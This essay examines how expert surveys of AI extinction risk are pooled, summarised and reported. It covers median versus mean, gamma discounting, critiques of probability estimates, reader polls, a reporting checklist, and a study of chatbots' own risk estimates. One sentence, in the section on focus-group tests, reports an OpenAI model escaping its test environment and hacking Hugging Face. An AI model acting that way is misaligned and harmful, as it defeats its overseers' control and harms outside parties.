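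These results support using the geometric mean of odds for active forecasters on ordinary questions, but they give much weaker support for using it on extinction risk. Metaculus forecasters, unlike ESPAI respondents, can revise their forecasts as news comes in and later find out whether they were right. Most Metaculus questions also have middling probabilities, and when all answers lie between 10 and 90 percent, the mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by less than three percentage points. On the extinction question, the rules give different results because of answers near zero, and nobody can check whether a forecaster who says one in a million deserves more weight than one who says one in a hundred.

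### Two ways to pool ESPAI's dates

The choice of pooling rule also changes ESPAI's forecasts of when AI will match human workers. Adamczewski pooled the respondents' curves with the median instead of the mean, which AI Impacts used. He also combined the survey's two definitions, one about every task and one about every occupation.

| Pooled curve | 20 percent chance by | 80 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|
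| Mean, every task | 2031 | 2110 |
| Mean, every occupation | 2051 | 2843 |
| Median, both definitions together | 2048 | 2103 |

Combining the definitions can't explain all of the change. A combined curve based on means would reach 80 percent between 2110 and 2843, but Adamczewski's curve reaches it in 2103. On all the questions he compared, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, which makes the group look surer about when the change will come. This happens because the answers are right-skewed for the early years and left-skewed for the late ones.

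The mean and median of the survey's raw answers can be far apart. Respondents who were asked for the chance that machines will be able to do every occupation within 50 years gave a mean of 24.7 percent and a median of 10 percent. Others were asked how many years it would take for that chance to reach 50 percent. Their median answer was 70 years, but their mean was about 784,000 years because a few people gave enormous numbers.

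Adamczewski rates the effect of switching to the median as high, but his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". He chose the median mainly for convenience, because the median curve is the same whether you pool the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. He would have liked to consider the geometric mean of odds, but too many respondents' curves were at 0 or 100 percent.

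### A survey in which the spread changed the answer

Economists faced a similar problem with climate policy. To compare the cost of cutting emissions now with benefits far in the future, they use a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future benefits. For *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) asked 2,160 economists for the right rate. Their answers ranged from −3 to 27 percent, with a mean just under 4 percent.

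Weitzman did not use that mean directly. At a rate *r*, one pound received in *H* years is worth e^(−*rH*) pounds today. He took the mean of these present values over all the economists and then worked out which single rate, *R*, would give the same result:

e^(−*RH*) = (e^(−*r*₁*H*) + … + e^(−*r*ₙ*H*)) / *n*

That rate falls as the horizon lengthens. Using his data, Freeman and Groom (2014) calculate in *Positively gamma discounting* that it is 4.00 percent for one year, 3.29 percent for 30 years, 2.41 percent for 100 years and 1.27 percent for 400 years. Over a long period, the economists with high rates value the future at almost nothing, so nearly all of the mean present value comes from those with low rates.

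Freeman and Groom illustrate this with two pairs of economists. One pair answers 3 and 5 percent, the other 1 and 7. Both pairs have a mean and median of 4 percent. By Weitzman's method, a benefit of £1 million in 100 years is worth about £28,000 today to the first pair and £184,000 to the second. A government that knew only the mean or the median would value the benefit at £18,000 in both cases.

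Something similar happens with extinction if the danger lasts. Suppose the invented panel's answers were the risk per century, constant for ten centuries. Averaging the answers first gives a risk of 18.4 percent per century and a 13 percent chance that humanity survives all ten. But if each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance is the mean of the eleven ten-century survival probabilities, which is 48 percent. The optimists account for most of that result, just as the economists with low discount rates did. The mean answer is enough for a decision about a single period if the loss is proportional to the risk, but a decision about many periods requires all the individual answers.

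Economists still dispute Weitzman's method. Freeman and Groom point out that his question was ambiguous. Some economists may have answered with an ethical view about future generations, and others with a forecast of interest rates. Asking more people partly cancels out forecasting errors but doesn't reduce ethical disagreement. If the answers were forecasts, the discount rate should hardly fall over time, even if the 2,160 economists together knew only as much as 12 independent ones. In that case, Weitzman's method makes the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon three times too high. Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, objects that no standard theory of social preferences supports the method in general.

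In a later survey, *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked over 200 experts for a discount rate and got answers from 0 to 10 percent, with a median of 2. They also asked which rates each expert would find acceptable, and more than three quarters were comfortable with 2 percent. People who give different numbers may still accept the same one as a basis for policy. If AI researchers gave a range they would accept as well as a best guess, we could see whether a pooled estimate of extinction risk would have similar support.

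### The objection that no pooled number deserves trust

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all of these figures as a basis for policy. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is to count similar past cases, but there are none for extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but no such theory of AI exists. The third is personal judgement, and in their view a percentage makes such a judgement look more rigorous than it is.

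Their argument is partly about democracy. A government that restricts the release of AI models that anyone can download and use burdens particular people and companies. It owes them an explanation, and citing the median expert's estimate of 5 percent doesn't provide one if the experts can't give one either. When they republished the essay in 2026, they made clear that they don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. They also don't object to researchers and private companies using estimates of AI risk.

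The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further and takes the disagreement as evidence of ignorance. The Irish Times quotes her as writing that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless", and so reveal little about the world. Alongside the quote, the newspaper cites a 30.5 percent chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200 and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100. These estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes and dates. But XPT participants also disagreed by many orders of magnitude about the same carefully defined question, so her point doesn't depend on comparing mismatched forecasts.

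Disagreement alone doesn't prove that every forecaster is clueless. As *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* points out, forecasters may give different answers because they have different information or use different parts of the same articles, so a group can know more than any of its members. If that explains the disagreement, their answers should move closer together once they share what they know. In the XPT, four months of exchanging arguments barely narrowed the gap, and this result is better support for Véliz's view than the argument she gives.

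Yet Véliz also writes that the superforecasters are "probably closer to an accurate prediction". Someone who knew nothing about the risk couldn't say that. She evidently thinks some considerations favour a low number, and anyone who thinks that has at least a rough estimate.

### Does acting without a number imply one?

Defenders of probability estimates reply that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would remove a fraction *f* of the risk of a loss *L*. It pays for itself if the probability of the loss is above

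*C* / (*f* × *L*)

If a precaution costs £1 billion and would halve the risk of a £100 billion loss, the break-even probability is 2 percent. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if no minister has said so. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments must set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasion. There are no past cases or reliable theory for that risk either, so their remark rests on the kind of judgement they reject as a basis for AI policy.

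The reply is correct but establishes less than its defenders often suggest. A minister who turns down a precaution may put the risk anywhere below 2 percent, whether at 1 percent or one in a million, or may doubt that the precaution would work or think it unfair. Every policy assumes some probability, but that doesn't justify any particular one, and the people a policy burdens can still ask for reasons.

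Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a pooled figure can't supply those reasons. But policymakers shouldn't ignore the estimates, because a rough estimate can be enough for a decision. The four figures for the invented panel range from 4.4 to 18.4 percent, so they all support the precaution if its break-even point is 2 percent and all count against it if the break-even point is 40 percent. The choice of pooling rule affects the decision only if the break-even point falls within that range.

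Some philosophers would not pool the answers into one number. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the field, includes methods that keep a set of probabilities instead. On a cautious version, one takes a precaution if every probability in the set supports it, rejects it if none does, and otherwise leaves the question open. The full set of eleven answers runs from 0.01 to 80 percent, so this rule would settle almost nothing. If the set were limited to the middle half of the panel, from 1 to 25 percent, one would take a precaution that breaks even at a risk of 0.5 percent and reject one that breaks even at 30 percent.

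The same check works on real answers if someone can put a rough value on the loss and on what the precaution would achieve. A policymaker choosing between ESPAI's 2023 median of 5 percent and its mean of 16.2 percent would make the same decision with either, unless the break-even point lay between them. If it did, the policymaker would have to judge whether the worried minority had information the others lacked or had merely guessed high, which can't be determined from the survey.

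## What do readers take away from different summaries, and how can the spread be reported?

Most readers see only one figure chosen by a journalist, not the full list of answers. It may be a median, a mean or the share of experts whose estimates reached some threshold. We found no experiment that compares how readers react to these three figures. The closest evidence comes from an informal poll and from tests of other messages about AI, so claims about how each figure affects readers are still largely guesswork.

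### A poll that quoted experts at 5 percent

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a poll of about 570 members of the American public, 500 of them in the main round. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short texts and estimated the likelihood again. Ten of the texts argued that AI is dangerous. The eleventh, a control, argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

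In the main round, 65 percent of participants gave the same estimate twice, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. Among those who read a real argument, the mean estimate rose by about 1.3 points. The argument from expert opinion did worse than the other ten texts, including the one about music. AI Impacts found this interesting because people constantly cite expert opinion in public to defend concern about extinction.

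The number in the text may explain the result. According to a commenter on the post, participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. Participants' own initial estimates had a median of 11 percent and a mean of 24 percent. More than half were therefore told that experts were less worried than they were, and those who trusted experts should have lowered their estimates. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* offered the same explanation. The version of the argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a range of 0.4 to 5 percent, which would presumably lower most readers' estimates further.

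If this explanation is right, the choice of summary can decide which way readers move. The 2023 ESPAI had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Someone who starts at 11 percent would find researchers less worried than herself if she read the median, and more worried if she read the mean. If, for illustration, everyone moved a fifth of the way towards the figure they read, the median participant would go from 11 percent to 9.8 after reading the survey's median, and to 12 after reading its mean. The mean of participants' estimates would fall in both cases, from 24 percent to 20.2 or 22.4, because people who start very high would come down either way. An experimenter who looked only at participants' mean estimate would conclude that both summaries reassure people, although reading the survey's mean would make at least half of them more worried.

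The poll, which AI Impacts calls "small and scrappy", is too small to establish any of this. With 500 people and eleven texts, about 45 people read each text. At the overall rates, about nine of them would raise their estimate and seven would lower it. The standard error of the difference between those two shares is about 9 percentage points. Even if all the texts worked equally well, the one on expert opinion would come last by chance one time in eleven. Participants also rated the text about music the third most compelling, and one participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to 0.

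An earlier round suggests that caveats affect readers too. When AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. After it removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. An article that warns about experts' forecasting skills might therefore lower readers' estimates, whichever figure it quotes.

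The answer format also affected people's estimates. They gave lower estimates when they clicked on ranges, which included "under 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent", than when they typed a number or moved a slider. The Harvard survey, with most of its ranges above 20 percent, may have raised its audience's estimates. Anyone testing summaries on readers would have to use the same answer format throughout.

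A simple experiment could test what readers take away from each summary. Researchers would randomly show each person the median, the mean, the threshold share or the quartiles, then ask what they think a typical AI researcher believes and how much researchers agree, and finally ask for their own estimate. But if readers' estimates vary as much as the researchers' did in 2023, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two groups would take more than 900 people in each.

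### Warnings from experts and messages about consensus

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The study compared topics, not ways of reporting a figure, but it suggests that even a well-chosen figure for extinction risk may leave many readers unmoved.

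Who gives the warning also seems to matter. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to register their reactions to scripts. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script replaced these warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment that summer and hacked the company Hugging Face. Engagious reports that this version had a "sizable persuasive effect".

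Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so it can't attribute the whole effect to the incident. It also didn't test survey figures, and conservatives may respond differently to an anonymous majority of researchers than to three executives with products to sell. In the first round, participants supported six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so whether a newspaper reported 5 percent or 16 percent would make little difference to their views on policy.

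Far more research has tested the effect of telling the public how many scientists agree about something. In *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016) told people the exact extent of scientific agreement on climate change, which the public had significantly underestimated. In experiments on climate messages, such information has generally corrected people's picture of what scientists think much more than it has changed their own beliefs or worries. Two experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* found that messages about scientific consensus raised support for AI research indirectly. The messages made people think that scientists agreed, which gave them more favourable beliefs and more hope.

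These findings apply only partly to ESPAI. A scientist can accept or reject the claim that humans are warming the climate, so the percentage who accept it has an obvious meaning. ESPAI respondents gave probabilities, so a writer has to pick a threshold before reporting a percentage of researchers. At a threshold of 10 percent, the 2024 respondents look evenly split, because 51 percent gave at least that probability. At 1 percent they look close to agreement, because the first quartile was 1 percent, which means that at least three quarters gave 1 percent or more. At 25 percent, the worried are a minority of 26 percent. A campaigner who knows the research on consensus messages would presumably choose the lowest threshold, and a sceptic would choose the highest.

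### Two readings of the same 2024 answers

Portfolio presented the 2024 results as evidence that fear of AI goes well beyond a few vocal insiders. It concluded that a significant share of researchers consider the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster too large to neglect, and that the recent wave of alarming news is more than media panic. Hanania concluded from the same survey's quartiles (1, 10 and 25 percent) that the field "can't agree on anything". He argued that outsiders can usually trust experts when they agree, but he saw no such agreement here.

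Both descriptions fit the data because they answer different questions. Portfolio asks whether researchers take the danger seriously, and a low threshold is enough to show that. At least three quarters of respondents gave 1 percent or more, and few people would ignore a 1 percent chance of losing everything. Hanania asks what the probability is, and the highest quarter of answers to that question were at least 25 times as high as the lowest quarter.

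Hanania's phrase is too strong, though, even for this survey. Large majorities wanted more AI safety research and worried about false information. Respondents were much more divided about the speed of AI development. Portfolio reports that 34 percent preferred faster progress, 34 percent preferred slower progress, and 29 percent preferred the current pace. So researchers agreed on some things, but readers can't infer their policy views from their risk estimates.

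People who disagree about the number may also still agree about what to do. A reader commenting on Hanania's post argued that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for much the same response, an effort to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude. This holds unless a precaution is worth taking at 17 percent but not at 2 percent. Another reader warned against using low estimates to argue against regulation, since some optimists may have given lower estimates because they expect governments to regulate AI.

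Portfolio mentions division as well as concern, so the two accounts are closer than their conclusions suggest. AI Impacts also put both in the subtitle of its report, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But readers tend to remember the conclusion, and their existing beliefs influence whether they see a given level of agreement as a consensus, so a worried reader and a sceptical one could each take the same three quartiles as confirmation of their view.

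### Why a spread of opinions is not a margin of error

When a summary says "researchers put the risk at 1 to 25 percent", at least half of the 2024 respondents answered at or beyond the ends of that range. People are used to opinion polls, where "42 percent, plus or minus 3" means that the true figure is probably close to 42. Someone who read the researchers' range the same way would wrongly assume that they jointly consider any figure outside it unlikely. More respondents gave 1 percent or less (at least a quarter) than gave an answer above 1 and below 10 (at most 24 percent).

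Readers can make the same mistake with a chart. In his comparison of researchers with language models, Kauk drew a line from 0 to 70 percent for the middle 90 percent of researchers' answers in 2023, and a short bar for the 95 percent confidence interval around their mean. The line shows how much the researchers disagreed, and the bar shows how precisely the survey measured their mean. If a newspaper reprinted only the bar, its readers would probably think that scientists knew the risk to within a percentage point or two.

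A report can keep readers from mistaking the spread of answers for a measurement of the risk by writing "Half of the researchers answered between 1 and 25 percent, and the rest answered lower or higher" instead of "The risk is 1 to 25 percent." The first wording is slightly loose, because many respondents answered exactly 1 or exactly 25 percent, but it makes clear that the range describes researchers' answers.

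Some readers who see such a wide spread may dismiss the whole survey. For readers who want an accurate estimate of the risk, discounting it would be partly justified. But readers who trust a survey only because a newspaper hid the disagreement are likely to feel misled when they see a different figure in another newspaper.

### The 2024 result at four lengths

The published figures are enough to write an informative headline:

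> AI catastrophe risk: a quarter of researchers say 1% or less, a quarter 25% or more

This summary shows that researchers disagree and roughly by how much, but it leaves out the middle of the distribution. "Catastrophe" is also a poor substitute for the outcome in the question, because a reader could take it to mean a stock market crash.

A single sentence has room for the outcome and the median:

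> In a December 2024 survey, the middle answer among AI researchers was a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, but a quarter answered 1 percent or less and a quarter 25 percent or more.

This would do for most news reports. It still doesn't tell readers how many people answered, how the survey found them or how many ignored the invitation. A paragraph can add all of that:

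In 2023, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues to take a survey, and about one in ten replied. It asked 1,489 of them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10 percent, but the mean was 18 percent because some researchers gave very high figures. A quarter answered 25 percent or more, and another quarter 1 percent or less. The answers are personal judgements about something that has never happened, and researchers who did not reply may see it differently.

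This version, at about a hundred words, mainly leaves out the effects of question wording. The 1,489 people answered three versions of the question, and Hanania's quartiles may describe only one of them. The upper quartile fits the combined answers, since 26 percent of all respondents gave an estimate of at least 25 percent, which puts the combined third quartile at 25 percent or higher.

A chart could show the spread as a row of 100 dots, each standing for one in every hundred respondents, ordered from the lowest answer to the highest. The 25th dot would be labelled 1 percent, the 50th 10 percent and the 75th 25 percent. Four colours would distinguish about 25 dots at 1 percent or less, 24 between 1 and 10 percent, 25 from 10 to just under 25 percent, and 26 at 25 percent or more.

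The dots are evenly spaced whatever the answers were, so the designer does not have to choose between an ordinary scale and a logarithmic one. But the row does not show the mean or how far apart the answers are. A dot for 1 percent could be next to a dot for one in a million. Labels near the ends of the row would help.

A histogram, with a bar for each range of answers, would show how answers cluster at round numbers and the long right-hand tail that raises the mean. It is the better choice for readers who are comfortable with charts. Kauk's chart uses a logarithmic scale and places all answers of 0.1 percent or less, including zeros, at the bottom of the axis. His caption explains this, and any such chart's caption should, because readers would otherwise take the zeros for small positive estimates.

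### "There is only room for one number"

The most famous headline about these surveys, "Half of researchers give at least 10 percent", contains two numbers, a share of people and a probability. Editors have printed versions of it for years, though an editor could reasonably object that a headline has room for only one number. The headline with two quarters is longer, but it would fit on most news sites.

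Another option is a headline without a number, such as the one Omni used for the Nordic poll, "Researchers are divided over the risk". This avoids false precision but gives no idea of the scale. The same headline would fit researchers divided between 0.1 and 1 percent or between 10 and 90 percent.

If an editor insists on one number, the median best describes researchers' views, provided the headline attributes it to a person. "Typical AI researcher sees 10% chance of AI catastrophe" does this, while "AI has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe" would repeat Gizmodo's mistake of presenting opinion as the risk itself. The article's first sentence should then give the answers at both ends of the range.

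The median is a bad choice for a headline about change. Because many respondents give round numbers, the median doubled between 2023 and 2024 although the answers moved only a little. "Slightly more researchers now see a 10 percent risk" would have been a less dramatic but more accurate headline than "researchers' fear of AI doubles".

### A checklist for reporting a survey

Six details are enough for a reader to judge most figures of this kind. The table fills them in for the 2024 round.

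| What to report | ESPAI, December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Exact outcome | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Time limit | None in the general question |
| Number who answered that question | 1,489 for the three versions together |
| Median with quartiles | 10 percent, with quartiles of 1 and 25 |
| Share at both ends | At least 25 percent gave 1 or less; 26 percent gave 25 or more |
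| Response rate | 10 percent |

Portfolio's article covers most of this. It explains that the outcome is broader than extinction, and it gives the response rate and the number of respondents for the combined answers. But it has no quartiles and gives only the upper end of the answers, so readers can't tell how many researchers put the risk near zero.

A summary should state the exact outcome first, because the same percentage can refer to very different events. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in three rounds. They judged that if society carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10 percent probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. With practical safety measures in place, they put five risks above 10 percent. "Catastrophic" included more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of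 more than $100 billion, which might not kill anybody.

*Will AI End Humanity?*, from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, reported this as a 10 percent chance that AI systems could cause catastrophic harm in the next five years. It included both the deaths and the financial loss, but reduced 18 separate judgements of "more than 10 percent" to a single 10 percent. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 percent. If they could only happen together, it would be 10 percent. The risks surely overlap, so the combined figure is somewhere in between, but the published summary doesn't give it.

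Just before this, NDTV quoted computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as estimating a 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans, potentially within a decade. A million deaths is about one eight-thousandth of the world's population. A reader who skims the article would see experts apparently agreeing on 10 percent, although one figure refers to human extinction and the other could refer to an expensive accident. ESPAI's median of 10 percent, published in the same month as the AI news that prompted the article, describes yet another outcome and has no deadline.

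Reporting the exact question sometimes makes for clumsy prose. The Forecasting Research Institute presented one of its panel's results as a plain probability, then rewrote it after readers objected. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the wording is now that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario in 2030. This is harder to read than "a 23 percent chance of rapid progress", but it matches the question the panel answered.

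Survey organisers can make the checklist easier to follow. AI Impacts suspects that its terse description of the 2022 survey's methods may have contributed to misunderstandings about how reliable the survey was. Journalists on deadline will copy what is in the first paragraph of a press release, so if the quartiles were there, more articles would probably include them.

### When a chatbot supplies the summary

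People who want to know what experts think can now also ask a chatbot, and Kauk's study shows how chatbots answer when asked for their own estimates. On 6 November 2026, he sent ESPAI's general question to language models from 33 developers through a single commercial platform. He asked each model five times at each setting for how long it reasons before answering, without web access. Each reply had to include a probability, a range that the model was 90 percent confident in, the most likely cause and a short explanation. The 3,330 requests cost about $35 in total.

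Kauk analysed 241 models, found that their answers clustered around 10 percent, and put that figure in the title of his paper. One number summarises the models' answers fairly accurately, but the researchers' answers varied far more, so a single figure would leave out most of the result.

The models' estimates are also becoming more alike, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones. Price made more difference than age. The typical estimate rose from 7 percent at the cheap end of the price range to 13.2 percent at the expensive end. Kauk uses price as a rough stand-in for capability, so more capable models may give higher estimates, but he notes that this is only an association. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates and mainly raised the upper end of the models' ranges, by 2.7 points at the maximum setting compared with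 a medium one.

Kauk cautions that the answers probably reflect the training data, including published expert polls. He thinks the models plausibly give an average of what people have written, further shaped by the training that developers use to guide their behaviour. He therefore warns that AI systems may convey "a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans". One way to test whether the published estimates influence the answers would be to train a model without them. He also used only one prompt, in English, and notes that a model's output is not a belief.

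The 2024 median of 10 percent can't explain all the models' estimates, because about half of the models came out before March 2026 and AI Impacts published its results in September. The older claim that half of researchers give at least 10 percent is a more likely influence, because newspapers and websites have repeated it since 2023. If so, the models are giving the threshold from that claim as a best guess. Someone who wants to know what researchers think would do better to ask a chatbot for the survey's quartiles, with the source, than for its own estimate.
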